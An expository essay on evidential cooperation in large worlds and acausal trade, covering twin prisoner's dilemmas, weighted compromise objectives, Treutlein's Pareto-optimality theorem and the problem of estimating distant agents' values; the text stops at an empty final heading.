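# Computing a shared compromise objective without communication, under uncertainty about others' values

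## What are traders who cannot communicate trying to compute?

In acausal trade, agents who cannot interact benefit each other by acting on their reasoning about what the others will do. Nobody can enforce a bargain between them, and an agent may lack direct evidence that its partners exist. *Acausal trade*, a reference entry on the Alignment Forum, traces the idea to a much-debated question in decision theory about how two players could rationally cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma that they play only once.

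A trader is an agent who takes part in a compromise without communicating with the others. To benefit from the compromise, traders need a common aim. The usual proposal is a compromise objective, a weighted sum of everyone's goals that each trader pursues wherever it is. Since traders cannot negotiate the weights, each has to work them out alone.

### Why one choice can be evidence about another

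In a prisoner's dilemma, two players separately choose to cooperate or defect. *Psychological Twin Prisoner's Dilemma* describes a version in which each player receives $1,000,000 if both cooperate and $1,000 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets $1,001,000 and the cooperator gets nothing. Defecting pays $1,000 more whatever the other player does, yet each player gets $999,000 less when both defect than when both cooperate. Trade without enforcement has the same structure, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* illustrates with two people who would each gain by swapping caps.

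Now suppose the players are twins who reason in the same way and know it. Defecting still adds $1,000 whatever the other does, but neither twin should expect one of them to cooperate while the other defects. Let p be the probability that their choices match. The expected payoff from cooperating is then p × $1,000,000, while the expected payoff from defecting is p × $1,000 plus (1 − p) × $1,001,000. Cooperating has the higher expected payoff when p exceeds 0.5005, so at these stakes the twins need not be exact copies.

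The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter called cooperation on these grounds superrationality. *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* (Oesterheld, 2017) adapts one of his games to twenty players. Each player either cooperates, which adds $2 to every other player's payoff, or defects, which adds $5 to her own. Each gets $5 if all twenty defect and $38 if all cooperate. A cooperator gives up $5, so cooperating is worthwhile for her if it raises the number of cooperators she should expect among the other nineteen by more than 2.5.

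Her choice is evidence about what the players in the other rooms will do, but it doesn't influence them, and other evidence can make it uninformative. Oesterheld imagines a postal worker with an excellent record of prediction who tells a player, just before she posts her answer, that eighteen of the others will defect. Her own decision now tells her hardly anything more about theirs, so the argument for cooperating no longer applies. This is one reason Oesterheld applies the argument to distant strangers and expects little from it among neighbours, who usually have better evidence about one another than their own choices.

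Decision theorists disagree about whether news of this sort should count. Under evidential decision theory, an agent picks the action with the highest expected utility given that she takes it, so what the action indicates about others matters. Under causal decision theory, only what the action brings about matters, and one should defect even against a twin. Treutlein (2023), in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, lists functional decision theory and some variants of causal decision theory alongside evidential decision theory as views that favour cooperation. The rest of the argument does not apply to people who hold standard causal decision theory, who are a sizeable group. Oesterheld cites a survey of professional philosophers in which about 30% took the causal side in Newcomb's problem, the best-known test case, and about 20% took the evidential side.

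The assumption of similarity is realistic for some agents. Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, point out that several AI agents may use the same decision-making module. They told each of nine language models how similar its opponent was in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, and six went from always defecting at 0% similarity to always cooperating at 100%.

### From twins to distant agents with other values

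Evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL), formerly called multiverse-wide superrationality (MSR), is the form of acausal trade in which one's own cooperation is evidence that similar agents elsewhere cooperate. If the universe is vast or infinite, it probably contains many civilisations that can never affect one another, and some of their inhabitants will think about problems like this one much as people on Earth do. Some of them will also care about what happens outside their own region.

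In Oesterheld's illustration, an agent cares only about reducing suffering and lives in a world with little suffering left. She can do one unit of good by her own values, or 100 units by the values of agents elsewhere who care about art, science and happy lives. Far away, another agent cares about art and interesting things, lives in a world already full of them, and could easily relieve a great deal of suffering. If each works only for her own values, both achieve little of what they value. If the two reason alike, the first agent's decision to help other value systems is evidence that the second does so too.

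Trade without communication requires agents who want different things but make decisions in similar ways. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Commenting on MSR, Part 1* argues that this combination is possible, since an agent who gets apples for pressing a button faces the same decision as one who gets money, provided each wants its reward equally strongly. However, DiGiovanni (2025), in *Why Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds might not be action-guiding*, suspects that agents' decisions correlate mostly with those of agents who share their values.

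In ECL, a trader helps whichever value systems she can help most, and expects that the agents best placed to help hers will likewise do so, even if they are not the agents she helps. In other forms of acausal trade, each party models or simulates the other's reasoning in enough detail to know that if it cooperates, the other will too. Treutlein treats ECL as the special case in which similarity replaces simulation, but doubts that there is a sharp line between the two. Even a similar agent is not identical, so a trader still has to reason about what that agent would do in a different position.

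### Superrational cake cutting

In the twenty-player game everyone faces the same choice, so it is clear what "the others will do as I do" means. Once the players differ, it is not. Oesterheld shows this with a game in which the currency is cake. Three players reason very much alike. They own different cakes and have different tastes, which they all know:

| | Values a strawberry cake at | Values a vanilla cake at | Owns |
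|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 strawberry, 1 vanilla |
| Player 2 | 4 | 1 | 3 vanilla |
| Player 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 strawberry |

Each trader may send any fraction of her cakes to the others, one box per recipient. All the boxes leave before any arrive, and nobody may talk.

If all three players keep what they have, their payoffs are 3, 3 and 1. Suppose instead that player 2 sends one vanilla cake to player 1 and two to player 3, and player 3 sends her strawberry cake to player 2. Player 1 then has one strawberry and two vanilla cakes, worth 1 + 4 = 5 to her. Player 2 has a strawberry cake, worth 4, and player 3 has two vanilla cakes, worth 2. All three players gain, even though player 1 sends nothing.

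Other exchanges also leave everyone better off. If both strawberry cakes go to player 2, who likes them best, and players 1 and 3 get two vanilla cakes each, the payoffs are 4, 8 and 2, again better for everyone than no exchange. The same is true of every division of the four vanilla cakes between players 1 and 3 that gives player 1 more than one and a half and fewer than three. There are infinitely many such divisions, and player 1 likes some much better than others. When she is deciding whether to give up her strawberry cake, she cannot work out, from knowing that the others think as she does, which parcel from player 2 would be the counterpart of hers.

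For each parcel she might send, a trader could in principle assign a probability to every combination of parcels the others would send, and then choose the best parcel. Oesterheld considers this unworkable when the players' positions differ, and suggests that she ask what objective all of them could adopt. If choosing an objective is evidence that the others choose the same one, each trader can use it to work out which parcel to send.

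### What a compromise objective is

A utility function assigns a number to each outcome so that an agent prefers one gamble to another exactly when the first has the higher expected utility. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, construct one from a person's preferences over fruit. They assign 1 to her favourite, a banana, and 0 to her least favourite, a coconut. The utility of a strawberry is then the probability of getting a banana, rather than a coconut, at which she is indifferent between the gamble and the strawberry. Any other two numbers would work as well for the banana and coconut, as long as the banana's is higher. We can therefore multiply a person's utilities by a positive number, or add a constant to them, without changing the preferences they represent. So the fact that player 2 assigns 4 to strawberry cake while player 1 assigns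 2 to vanilla does not show that player 2 enjoys her favourite more.

The disagreement point is what each party gets if there is no compromise. In the cake game, it is 3, 3 and 1. A party's gains from trade are whatever the compromise gives her beyond that, so the gains in the first exchange are 2, 1 and 1. An outcome is Pareto optimal if nobody can do better without someone else doing worse. The first exchange is not Pareto optimal, because player 1 could afterwards swap her strawberry cake for one of player 3's vanilla cakes. This would raise player 1 from 5 to 6 and leave player 3 no worse off.

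Utility functions are additively separable when each is a sum of separate contributions, one from each trader's action. Writing $a_j$ for what trader $j$ does and $u_{i,j}$ for what this contributes to trader $i$, the condition is

$$u_i(a_1,\dots,a_n)=\sum_j u_{i,j}(a_j).$$

The cake players satisfy it, because a vanilla cake is worth the same to player 1 whatever else is in her boxes. Someone who wants to maximize total happiness in the universe also satisfies it. Someone who cares about average happiness does not, nor does someone who wants a certain theorem proved somewhere but places no value on a second proof.

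If a compromise preference satisfies the axioms of expected utility, and ranks one prospect at least as high as another whenever every party does, it must be a weighted sum of the parties' utility functions. This theorem goes back to Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, and does not specify the weights. Nascimento (2025), in *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation*, proves that a compromise that respects unanimity only approximately still lies close to a weighted sum.

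With a weight $\lambda_i$ for each party, the compromise objective is $\sum_i \lambda_i u_i$. Additive separability makes this something a trader can act on alone, since the objective then splits into one piece per trader. Trader $j$ has only to choose the action that maximises

$$\sum_i \lambda_i\, u_{i,j}(a_j),$$

and nobody else's action appears in that expression.

The outcome depends heavily on the weights. If the three cake players each have a weight of 1, a strawberry cake counts for most with player 2 and a vanilla cake for most with player 1, so everyone sends their strawberry cakes to player 2 and their vanilla cakes to player 1. The payoffs are 8, 8 and 0. The total rises from 7 to 16, but player 3 loses the one cake she had and would have done better to stay out. If player 3 has a weight of 3 instead, she gets all the vanilla cakes and the payoffs are 0, 8 and 4, so player 1 would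 have done better to stay out. At a weight of exactly 2, a vanilla cake counts the same with player 1 as with player 3, so every division of the vanilla cakes between them ties. Some of these divisions benefit all three players, but the players need another rule to choose one.

### Four questions in a chain

A trader who wants to act on a compromise objective has to answer four questions, each of which depends on the answers before it.

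1. *Who takes part?* The relevant agents are those whose decisions go together with the trader's own. Their types matter too, a type being a trader's values together with its situation and options; many traders may share one. Where the existence of an agent is uncertain, *Acausal trade* suggests weighting the effort spent on it by the probability that it exists.
2. *What do they want?* More exactly, what do they want to happen in the trader's own region? An agent who cares only about its own surroundings is beyond anyone else's help.
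3. *How much does each count?* Here the trader needs the weights. Preferences alone do not supply them, as the cake game shows, so she needs a rule, perhaps one from bargaining theory.
4. *Which action follows?* Given the first three answers, she looks for whatever she can do, with her own resources, that adds most to the weighted sum.

The cake players are given the first two answers. They know that there are three of them, that they think alike, and what each one owns and likes. A real trader would know none of this for certain. Treutlein therefore models ECL as a bargaining problem with incomplete information, in which each trader has only probabilities for the others' types. Oesterheld claims only that we can find at least weak evidence about what distant agents value.

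Uncertainty about another player's values can change what a trader does even when the weights stay the same. Suppose that player 3 has a weight of 3 in the cake game, and that player 2 thinks player 3 is equally likely to value a vanilla cake at 1 or at 0. A vanilla cake sent to player 3 then adds an expected 3 × 0.5 = 1.5 to the sum, while one sent to player 1 adds 2, so player 2 sends all her vanilla to player 1. If player 1 knows that player 3 values vanilla at 1, she still sends hers to player 3. Both players have used the same weights and calculated correctly, but they are no longer carrying out the same plan.

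## Why does everyone have to maximise the same weighted sum?

The cake players at least agreed on the weights. Traders who use different weights usually miss some outcome that every party would have preferred, and they can't correct this afterwards because they can't communicate. Treutlein proves a theorem to this effect.

### Alice and Bob

Alice has 10 units of a resource and Bob has 5. They cannot interact, but each cares about what happens where the other lives, and each can divide their own units between Alice's goals and Bob's. Treutlein adapts the example from one by Stuart Armstrong, who wrote a series of posts on acausal trade.

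Alice's utility is linear: she gets 1 for every unit that either of them spends on her. Bob's utility has diminishing returns. A trader who spends $s$ units on Bob gives him a utility of $\sqrt{2s}$, so the first half unit gives him 1, and the next one and a half units give him 1 more.

It is convenient to describe a trader's choice by $y$, the utility that the trader produces for Bob. Producing $y$ takes $y^2/2$ units, which would otherwise have gone to Alice. If Alice chooses $y_A$ and Bob chooses $y_B$, their payoffs are

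$$\text{Alice: } 15-\tfrac12\left(y_A^2+y_B^2\right),\qquad \text{Bob: } y_A+y_B.$$

Without trade, Alice spends nothing on Bob and gets a payoff of 10, while Bob spends all 5 units on himself and gets $\sqrt{10}\approx 3.16$.

A small increase from any level $y$ lowers Alice's utility by $y$ times as much as it raises Bob's. A trader who gives Alice's utility a weight of 1 and Bob's a weight of $L$ therefore keeps increasing $y$ until it reaches $L$ or the resource runs out. The resource runs out at $y=3.16$ for Bob and $y=4.47$ for Alice.

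| | Alice's $y$ | Bob's $y$ | Alice's payoff | Bob's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No trade | 0 | 3.16 | 10 | 3.16 |
| Alice uses $L=1$, Bob uses $L=3$ | 1 | 3 | 10 | 4 |
| Both use $L=2$ | 2 | 2 | 11 | 4 |
| Both use $L=1$ | 1 | 1 | 14 | 2 |

In the second row, both traders make a concession. Alice gives Bob's goals some weight, and Bob spends a little less on himself than he would have alone. Yet Alice ends up with what she would have had without trade. If both had used a weight of 2, Bob would still have received 4, and Alice would have received 11.

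### Rates of exchange

The unit is lost because Alice and Bob stop at different rates of exchange between her utility and his. At the margin, Alice gives up 1 unit of her utility per unit for Bob when she stops at $y=1$, and 3 when Bob stops at $y=3$. She would lose less if she produced more of Bob's utility and he produced less. If she goes from 1 to 2, she loses 1.5, and if he goes from 3 to 2, she gets back 2.5. Bob's total stays at 4, and Alice gains 1. If Alice went slightly above 2, both would gain.

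The two traders can still gain from such a shift as long as their rates differ and neither has run out of resources, but not once the rates are equal. A trader's rate is her $L$, so every outcome in which both traders use the same $L$ is Pareto optimal.

The rates differ most when there is no trade. Alice could then give Bob his first 0.1 of utility by giving up only 0.005 of her own, while Bob could give up 0.1 to give her about 0.31. Treutlein points out that this is typical. Someone who has pursued only her own goals has already taken every opportunity that was worth much to her, so she loses almost nothing by giving others a first small amount. The economist Robin Hanson called this idea "marginal charity". How far trade can go from there depends on how quickly the loss grows with each further amount given. If it grows very steeply, the rates become equal after a tiny shift, and there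 is little to gain from trading.

### The theorem

The general result covers any number of traders. Let $F_j$ be the set of everything that trader $j$ can produce, where each point of $F_j$ lists the utilities $x_{1,j},\dots,x_{n,j}$ that she produces for parties 1 to $n$. Treutlein takes these sets to be convex, meaning that any mixture of two points in the set is also in the set. This holds if traders can randomise between actions. Trader $j$ gives party $i$ a weight of $\mu_{i,j}$ and picks the point of $F_j$ that maximises

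$$\sum_i \mu_{i,j}\,x_{i,j}.$$

With additively separable utility functions, the outcome is just the sum of the points that the traders pick. Treutlein's Theorem 6 has two parts:

- If all traders use the same weights, and all the weights are positive, the outcome is Pareto optimal.
- If the sets $F_j$ have smooth boundaries and any two traders use different weights, the outcome is not Pareto optimal.

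Only the ratios between a trader's weights matter here, so the proof first rescales everyone's weights to a common length. Two lists of weights are "different" if they are not proportional.

If each trader maximises her own piece of a common weighted sum, together they maximise the whole sum. Any outcome that was better for one party and worse for none would have a higher weighted sum, so no such outcome is possible. The weights must be positive because a trader who gave someone zero weight could waste things that only that person wants without lowering the sum.

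For the second part, Treutlein works backwards from a Pareto optimal outcome. Because the set of possible outcomes is convex, this outcome maximises the weighted sum for some list of weights, $\nu$. Each trader's contribution must then be the best available to her under $\nu$, since otherwise she could raise the sum by switching to a better one. But she chose that contribution because it was best under her own weights. Where the boundary of her set of possible contributions is smooth, only one list of weights, up to scaling, makes a given point the best. Her weights must therefore be proportional to $\nu$, and so must every other trader's.

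According to Oesterheld, traders who want the full gains should all maximise the same *impartially* weighted sum. The theorem supports using the same weights, but not the requirement that they be impartial. It rules out a compromise in which each trader gives extra weight to her own values, since the traders would then maximise different sums, but it allows weights that favour one party if everybody uses them. When Alice and Bob both use $L=1$, the outcome is Pareto optimal, but Bob gets 2 and would have done better on his own. Both gain only if the common $L$ lies between about 1.58 and 2.24, and the theorem gives no reason to prefer one value in that range to another. It also does not show how much the traders lose when their weights differ slightly.

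### Kinks: different weights, same action

Smooth boundaries are a fair assumption for traders who can adjust their actions by any small amount. Treutlein suggests that the continuum of possible actions in the real world might justify it. But if a trader has only a few options, her frontier (the edge of $F_j$, where she can only give more to one party by giving less to another) consists of flat pieces that meet at corners, even if she can randomise.

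At a corner, or kink, a range of weights leads to the same action. In the cake game, if everyone gives players 1 and 2 a weight of 1, any weight below 2 for player 3 sends the vanilla cakes to player 1. One player could use 0.5 and another 1.9, and they would still act as if they had agreed. Bob also has a kink at the point where he runs out of resources, so any $L$ above 3.16 makes him spend everything on himself.

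Treutlein expects the theorem to carry over "to some degree" to frontiers with kinks, where slightly different weights would do no harm. *Increasing Value of Information Implies Separable Utility* (2025) sets out, in an appendix, a standard fact of convex geometry that makes this exact. Each trader has a set of weight lists for which her action would have been a best choice. The combined outcome is best for a given list exactly when that list is in every trader's set. So if the sets share a list of positive weights, the outcome is Pareto optimal, even if no trader used that list.

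This can make even quite large differences in weights harmless. If player 1 gives player 3 a weight of 1.5 and player 2 gives her a weight of 3, then player 1 keeps her vanilla cake and player 2 sends all of hers to player 3. Both choices would also have been among the best if both players had used a weight of exactly 2, so no other choices would have benefited all the players.

Other differences in weights are too large to be harmless, even with corners. Suppose that players 1 and 2 each give their own utility a weight of 5 and everyone else's a weight of 1. Player 1 then keeps her strawberry cake, which is right only if her weight is at least four times player 2's. Player 2 keeps her vanilla cakes, which is right only if her weight is at least twice player 1's. No positive weights satisfy both conditions. Exchanging one strawberry cake for one vanilla cake would have raised player 1's payoff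 by 1 and player 2's by 3.

### Flat frontiers: same weights, different actions

When part of the frontier is flat, the traders can agree on the weights and still not know which point to choose. In Treutlein's Example 17, two players can each produce any pair of utilities that adds up to 1, and both get 0 without a compromise. If both have a weight of 1, every point on the frontier has the same weighted sum.

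Suppose the players aim for a payoff of 1 each. Many plans would achieve this. In one, player 1 produces 2 for herself and −1 for player 2, while player 2 produces −1 for player 1 and 2 for himself. In another, each player produces 0.5 for both. But if player 1 follows the first plan and player 2 follows the second, their contributions are (2, −1) and (0.5, 0.5), which add up to 2.5 for player 1 and −0.5 for player 2. Player 2 would have done better without a compromise, even though each player's action belongs to a plan that would have given both of them 1.

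The same thing can happen with cake when player 3 has a weight of exactly 2. Suppose the players want to split the four vanilla cakes evenly between players 1 and 3, and send both strawberry cakes to player 2. In one plan, player 1 keeps her vanilla cake, and player 2 sends one to her and two to player 3. In a second plan, player 1 sends hers to player 3, and player 2 sends two to player 1 and one to player 3. If player 1 follows the second plan and player 2 follows the first, player 1 ends up with a single vanilla cake, which is worth 2 to her, down from the 3 she started with.

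Treutlein's Proposition 18 applies to any Pareto optimal target. If each trader independently picks a contribution that belongs to some way of reaching the target, the result is still Pareto optimal, because all these contributions maximise the same weighted sum. A mismatch between their choices therefore moves utility from one party to another without wasting any. In Example 17, the payoffs still add up to 2.

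The case for everyone maximising the same weighted sum depends on additive separability, meaning that the value of one trader's action doesn't depend on what the others do. If someone wants a theorem proved but places no value on a second proof, the best plan may be for exactly one of two traders to prove it. The weights don't determine which trader should do it, so both may do the work, or neither.

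With separable utilities, Proposition 19 removes the ambiguity if the set of possible outcomes is strictly convex, meaning that its boundary has no flat stretches. Suppose that a trader could reach the target with either of two different contributions. If she switched from one to the other while everyone else's contributions stayed the same, the outcome would move to a new point, which by Proposition 18 is also Pareto optimal. Every point in between would be Pareto optimal too, so the boundary would have a flat stretch, contradicting strict convexity. Alice and Bob don't face this ambiguity because each has a single best $y$ once they know $L$.

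Prices in markets raise a similar difficulty. At equilibrium prices, buyers can reach the best overall allocation by each choosing what they like best, but only if those who are indifferent between several goods choose the right ones. *Do Prices Coordinate Markets?* (Hsu, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2015) describes a market with as many goods as buyers and one copy of each good. Each buyer values a good of her own at 1, and all buyers also value one particular good at 1. The lowest equilibrium prices are zero, so nearly everyone is indifferent between her own good and the popular one. If they decide by coin toss, about half will try to take the popular good. Hsu and colleagues also construct a random version of this market in which no tie-breaking rules that the buyers follow separately can prevent large excess demand. But they prove that, for a broad class of valuations without exact coincidences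 among the buyers' valuations, demand for any good exceeds supply by at most one.

Treutlein likewise considers trouble from flat frontiers very unlikely, because at least two traders would need flat stretches with exactly matching slopes, and each frontier has only countably many flat stretches. This is an intuition that Treutlein has not formalised, and it is less convincing when traders have similar options. In the cake game, vanilla cakes trade off player 1's utility against player 3's at the same rate whoever owns them, and traders of the same type have identical frontiers, so their slopes always match.

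Traders of the same type can coordinate easily. If some combination of their contributions reaches the target, each can contribute the average instead. The total stays the same, and the average is available to all of them because they share a convex set of possible contributions. Traders of different types may have to rely on a focal point, a solution that separate reasoners pick because each expects the others to find it salient. In Example 17, Treutlein's candidate focal point is the symmetric choice, in which each player produces 0.5 for both.

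## What does each trader have to estimate, and from what evidence?

Alice and Bob could work out which weights benefit them both because each knew the other's resources and utility function. A trader in ECL lacks this information about her partners, so before acting on a compromise objective she has to estimate which agents take part, what share of them hold each value system, what each value system recommends in each situation, what scale to measure its gains on, and how much power and opportunity its holders have.

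### A survey of all minds is the wrong survey

A trader's choice is evidence only about agents who decide in a similar way, so even a complete survey of what every mind in the universe values would not give her the shares she needs. Oesterheld argues that traders can leave out everyone who does not cooperate on the basis of such evidence, since every trader knows that this exclusion won't affect her. *Cooperating with aliens and AGIs* likewise limits the relevant agents, to a first approximation, to those who engage in ECL themselves.

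The values of the agents who take part can differ greatly from the values of all minds. Imagine 1,000 minds, of whom 900 care about beauty and 100 about knowledge. If 1% of the first group and half of the second reason about ECL as the trader does, 59 agents take part, and 50 of them care about knowledge. Knowledge then gets about 85% of the weight in the compromise, although a survey of all 1,000 minds would give it only 10%.

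A trader also has to estimate how strongly other agents' decisions correlate with its own, not only how many agents hold each value. In *Implications of ECL* (2023), Finnveden multiplies the number of agents who hold a value, weighted by their power, by their average correlation with the trader. If ten times as many agents share the trader's view of suffering as share its view of a good future, but they correlate with the trader half as strongly, then reducing suffering becomes five times as valuable relative to bringing about that future.

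A trader shouldn't exclude agents from the compromise merely because they can't help her in return, since the agents who help her need not be the ones she helps. In Oesterheld's example, Luca cares only about conscious experience and believes that no computation can produce it. He therefore doesn't care what the inhabitants of purely computable universes do there, but he still has a reason to help them if he gives up little by doing so.

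Oesterheld adds that, to gain from the compromise, an agent who reasons in the right way must also care about the state of the world where other traders live. Traders there must be able to discover what she wants and bring it about, and she must end up better off than if everyone had pursued their own aims.

Correlation also comes in degrees. Suppose that two traders can each keep a benefit $u$ or give the other a benefit $b$. Let $P(C\mid C)$ be the probability that the other gives if she gives, and $P(C\mid D)$ the probability that he gives if she keeps. Giving has an expected payoff of $P(C\mid C)\,b$, and keeping has one of $u+P(C\mid D)\,b$. She should therefore give if

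$$b>\frac{u}{P(C\mid C)-P(C\mid D)}.$$

With perfect correlation, $b$ only has to exceed $u$. If the other's choice matches hers 80% of the time, the denominator is 0.6 and $b$ has to exceed five thirds of $u$. In effect, she gives his utility a weight of 0.6 and her own a weight of 1, while he does the reverse. This difference in weights can leave both worse off, as Treutlein's theorem suggests. If each can keep 3 or give the other 4, both keep 3, although both would have had 4 if both had given. Traders who discount others by correlation aren't maximising a common objective, because each has her own correlations.

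Finnveden and DiGiovanni disagree about how steep the discount would be. Finnveden notes that the argument for ECL looks much the same whatever one's values are, which suggests that a decision to act on it is evidence about people with all kinds of values. But it may be especially strong evidence about people who resemble the trader in many ways, including their values. He guesses that his decisions provide at least 10% as much evidence about people with other values as about people who share his. DiGiovanni expects this imbalance for humans and early AIs, and probably for superintelligent AIs too, and thinks it may be large enough to make ECL useless as a guide to action.

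### Values, scales and opportunities

To decide what to do, a trader needs a list of value systems with their shares and also a ranking of actions for every situation that some trader might face. Under a value system that favours reducing suffering, for example, the best action in a world full of disease is different from the best action in a world with almost none.

A trader also has to decide which of another agent's preferences to count. Oesterheld counts only preferences about distant events, because a stranger in another galaxy can't affect, for example, how the agent's friends behave. He also considers correcting preferences for ignorance, since a thirsty woman who asks for a glass of water wouldn't want it if she knew it was poisoned. But the same reasoning could lead a mother to conclude that everyone would put her son before all other children if they spent enough time with him.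 Oesterheld proposes correcting each agent's values in whatever way that agent would endorse, though he admits that this seems very difficult to find out.

The scale matters because traders often want to compare gains. In the units used so far, Alice and Bob gain equally at an $L$ of about 2.03, where each gains 0.89. Multiplying Bob's utility function by ten doesn't change his preferences, but the gains now look equal when the two traders act as they would at an $L$ of 1.69 in the old units, where Bob gains only 0.21 in those units. A trader who wants to equalise gains therefore needs a way to fix the units, which normalisation methods provide.

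The holders of a value system may also have much power but little opportunity, commanding many resources but living where they can do little for anyone else, or the reverse. How much they can contribute depends on both their power and their opportunities, and how much they can receive depends on everyone else's opportunities.

### An ideal procedure that runs in a circle

Lukas Gloor puts these estimates together in CLR's *Commenting on MSR, Part 2* (2018), a post on the blog of the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR). An ideal reasoner with unlimited time would

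1. set up a weighted sum of the traders' utility functions;
2. choose the weights so that, if everyone adopts the sum, all get the same expected gains, perhaps in proportion to their power;
3. maximise the result.

The second step contains nearly all the work, and Gloor breaks it down further:

- 2.1. List the traders' value systems and rank the most promising actions for each of them in every situation.
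- 2.2. Improve these actions where a change would benefit several value systems at once.
- 2.3. Form a preliminary objective, weighting each value system by how common it is among traders and how influential its holders are.
- 2.4. Predict which actions all the traders would take if they tried to follow this objective, allowing for their various kinds of irrationality, and add up what each value system gets.
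- 2.5. Use a fair bargaining solution to adjust the weights until all value systems benefit roughly equally on a common scale.

Without the last step, value systems that are hard to benefit would get very little, because traders could nearly always achieve more by benefiting other value systems.

The procedure is circular because the right weights depend on what the traders will do, which in turn depends on the weights. After an adjustment in step 2.5, the reasoner therefore has to redo the predictions from step 2.4.

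Repeated adjustment works for Alice and Bob. At $L=1$, Alice gains 4 and Bob does worse than he would alone, so $L$ has to rise. At $L=2$, Alice gains 1 and Bob gains 0.84, and a small further increase makes their gains equal. In the cake game, the same method never settles on a weight. Player 3 loses out at any weight below 2 and player 1 at any weight above it, so correcting the weight for one makes the other lose out. A weight of exactly 2 doesn't determine how the vanilla cakes are divided.

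Oesterheld suspects that suitable weights exist mainly when each trader's expected gains vary continuously with the weights. A large population may come close to this continuity, since a small change in the weights would change only a few traders' decisions at a time. But a trader must also be able to compute the fixed point to use it, and Gloor warns readers not to attempt even an approximation by these steps.

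### One planet's worth of evidence

The most readily available evidence is the trader's own values. A commenter on the blog post *Acausal normalcy* calls them one sample among countless others and concludes that they should influence one's actions only very slightly. For example, if a trader knows of 100 value systems, regards every division of the traders among them as equally likely, and treats herself as a random draw, Bayes' rule raises her estimate for her own value system from 1% to about 2%. The sample is tiny, but it comes from the right population, because she certainly reasons about ECL in her own way.

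Her neighbours are far more numerous, but they share an evolutionary past and much of their history, so they are far from independent samples. Most of them also don't take part in the trade. Oesterheld therefore looks for groups on Earth that resemble traders. In a survey of philosophers, choices in Newcomb's problem correlated only weakly with other views and hardly at all with choices in the trolley problem, a standard test of moral outlook. Members of the online forum LessWrong chose the evidential side in Newcomb's problem about ten times as often as the causal side. They also cared more about animals than most people in Western countries do, and only a few percent called themselves conservative.

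Such a group is hard to interpret because some of its values may go naturally with an interest in decision theory, while others may be accidents of who founded the forum and whom they attracted. Oesterheld also points out that early adopters can be a misleading guide to later ones. Computer users in 1970 were technically skilled and unusual, but the typical user of the past 50 years is more like an ordinary young person in a rich country.

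Research on how people think about distant events avoids some of these problems. Paul Bain and colleagues (2013), whose work Oesterheld discusses, asked people to imagine society in 2050 after changes such as the legalisation of marijuana. The only expectation that reliably predicted support for a change was that it would make people more caring and moral. Expected effects on crime, poverty or economic development mattered less or not at all. If people feel the same about distant civilisations, many traders may want the inhabitants of those civilisations to be caring and moral, a goal that few moral philosophers discuss. But participants may have taken kindness as a sign that people would be better off. Traders would also disagree about what moral behaviour is if, for example, one were a devout Jain and another a devout Salafist.

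### Evolution, reflection and artificial minds

To estimate values on other planets, a trader can ask what produces values. Oesterheld notes that, on conventional views of physics, nearly all agents either evolved or descend from agents who did. He proposes taking human values as candidates and asking whether biological and cultural evolution would favour them elsewhere. Concern for others who can return a favour is a good candidate, unlike attachment to the Bible or the United States. The method is easy to abuse, because an evolutionary story can easily be invented for almost any human custom.

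Finnveden makes only basic guesses about what aliens value. He thinks they probably prefer more space to less, and cooperative neighbours to aggressive ones. He is more confident about values that some humans hold, because we know these arose in at least one evolved species. He also suggests that a dislike of suffering may be much more widespread than any detailed picture of a good future, which might depend on many peculiarities of human psychology.

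A trader can't safely replace the distribution of others' values with the values she expects to reach herself on reflection. If reflection led all rational agents to the same values, as some moral realists believe, the estimate would be easier, but most of the reason to trade would disappear. Oesterheld doubts that reflection leads to such agreement, because decision theories concern how to achieve goals, whatever those are. *What can we say about the cosmic host*, a discussion of whether advanced civilisations might share norms, argues that the assumption of convergent thinking among aliens and superintelligent AIs needs better grounding.

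Evolved values may also be a poor guide to the values of the agents who hold most of the power. Some civilisations destroy themselves or never leave home, and others may build AIs whose values differ from their own. In *Can we benefit the values of distant AIs?*, Finnveden is unsure whether ECL gives us reason to benefit such AIs. AIs with values their makers didn't intend probably think less like us than evolved aliens do, and face less similar decisions. They may also not care about distant places or be interested in ECL. Even if ECL does give us reason to benefit them, he finds it very difficult to tell which changes to AI systems built on Earth would be good by their standards. This work gives reasons to put less weight on such AIs, but hardly any evidence about what they want.

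### Learning by simulation

Very capable reasoners could do better. Bostrom, in *AI creation and the cosmic host* (2024), presumes that the most advanced members of a cosmic community could run vast numbers of simulations of human-like histories. They could watch values emerge thousands of times, whereas we have seen it happen once. They would still need to know which starting conditions are common in the universe, since a simulation shows only what follows from the conditions put into it.

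A trader who simulates others can also learn too much. If she watches an accurate copy of a distant trader decide whether to cooperate, her own choice is no longer evidence about what that trader does. To preserve that evidence, she would have to study what the distant trader wants and stop the simulation before it reaches the decision.

The prospect of better methods mainly gives humans a reason to leave the details to others. Oesterheld and Finnveden both expect future agents to know much more about distant values, and Oesterheld argues that humans can help those agents cooperate well without knowing the values now.

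### Why careful traders see different samples

Gloor lists nine ways in which traders can differ. Each affects at least one of the estimates, as the last column indicates.

| Asymmetry | How traders differ | What it affects |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency | How common their values are among traders | Shares |
| Sunk costs and risk aversion | How much they have invested in their present priorities, and how willing they are to gamble on new ones | Predicted actions |
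| Salience of cooperation | How likely they are to discover ECL; people at odds with those around them may think about cooperation more | Who takes part |
| Knowledge of others | How many other value systems they have come across | Shares |
| Being known | How easily strangers can guess their values; utilitarianism is easier to guess than a local custom | Shares, as others see them |
| Ease of benefiting | How often anyone can do much for their values | Opportunity |
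| Maturity of the civilisation | Whether they live early or late; later civilisations may contain more traders | Who takes part |
| Expertise | Which causes they understand and are good at | Recommended actions |
| Mainstream bias | Whether they are drawn to high-status causes or put off by them | Predicted actions |

A trader on a planet where everyone has the same values will reasonably give those values a large share of the compromise, while a trader on Earth will not. In another of Oesterheld's examples, some universes have laws so simple that their inhabitants see no reason to think other universes exist. These inhabitants may cooperate only with others in their own universe, while people in more complicated universes also include the inhabitants of the simple ones. More careful reasoning wouldn't necessarily remove these differences, since each trader may be drawing the right conclusion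 from the evidence she has.

### Are there too many possible agents?

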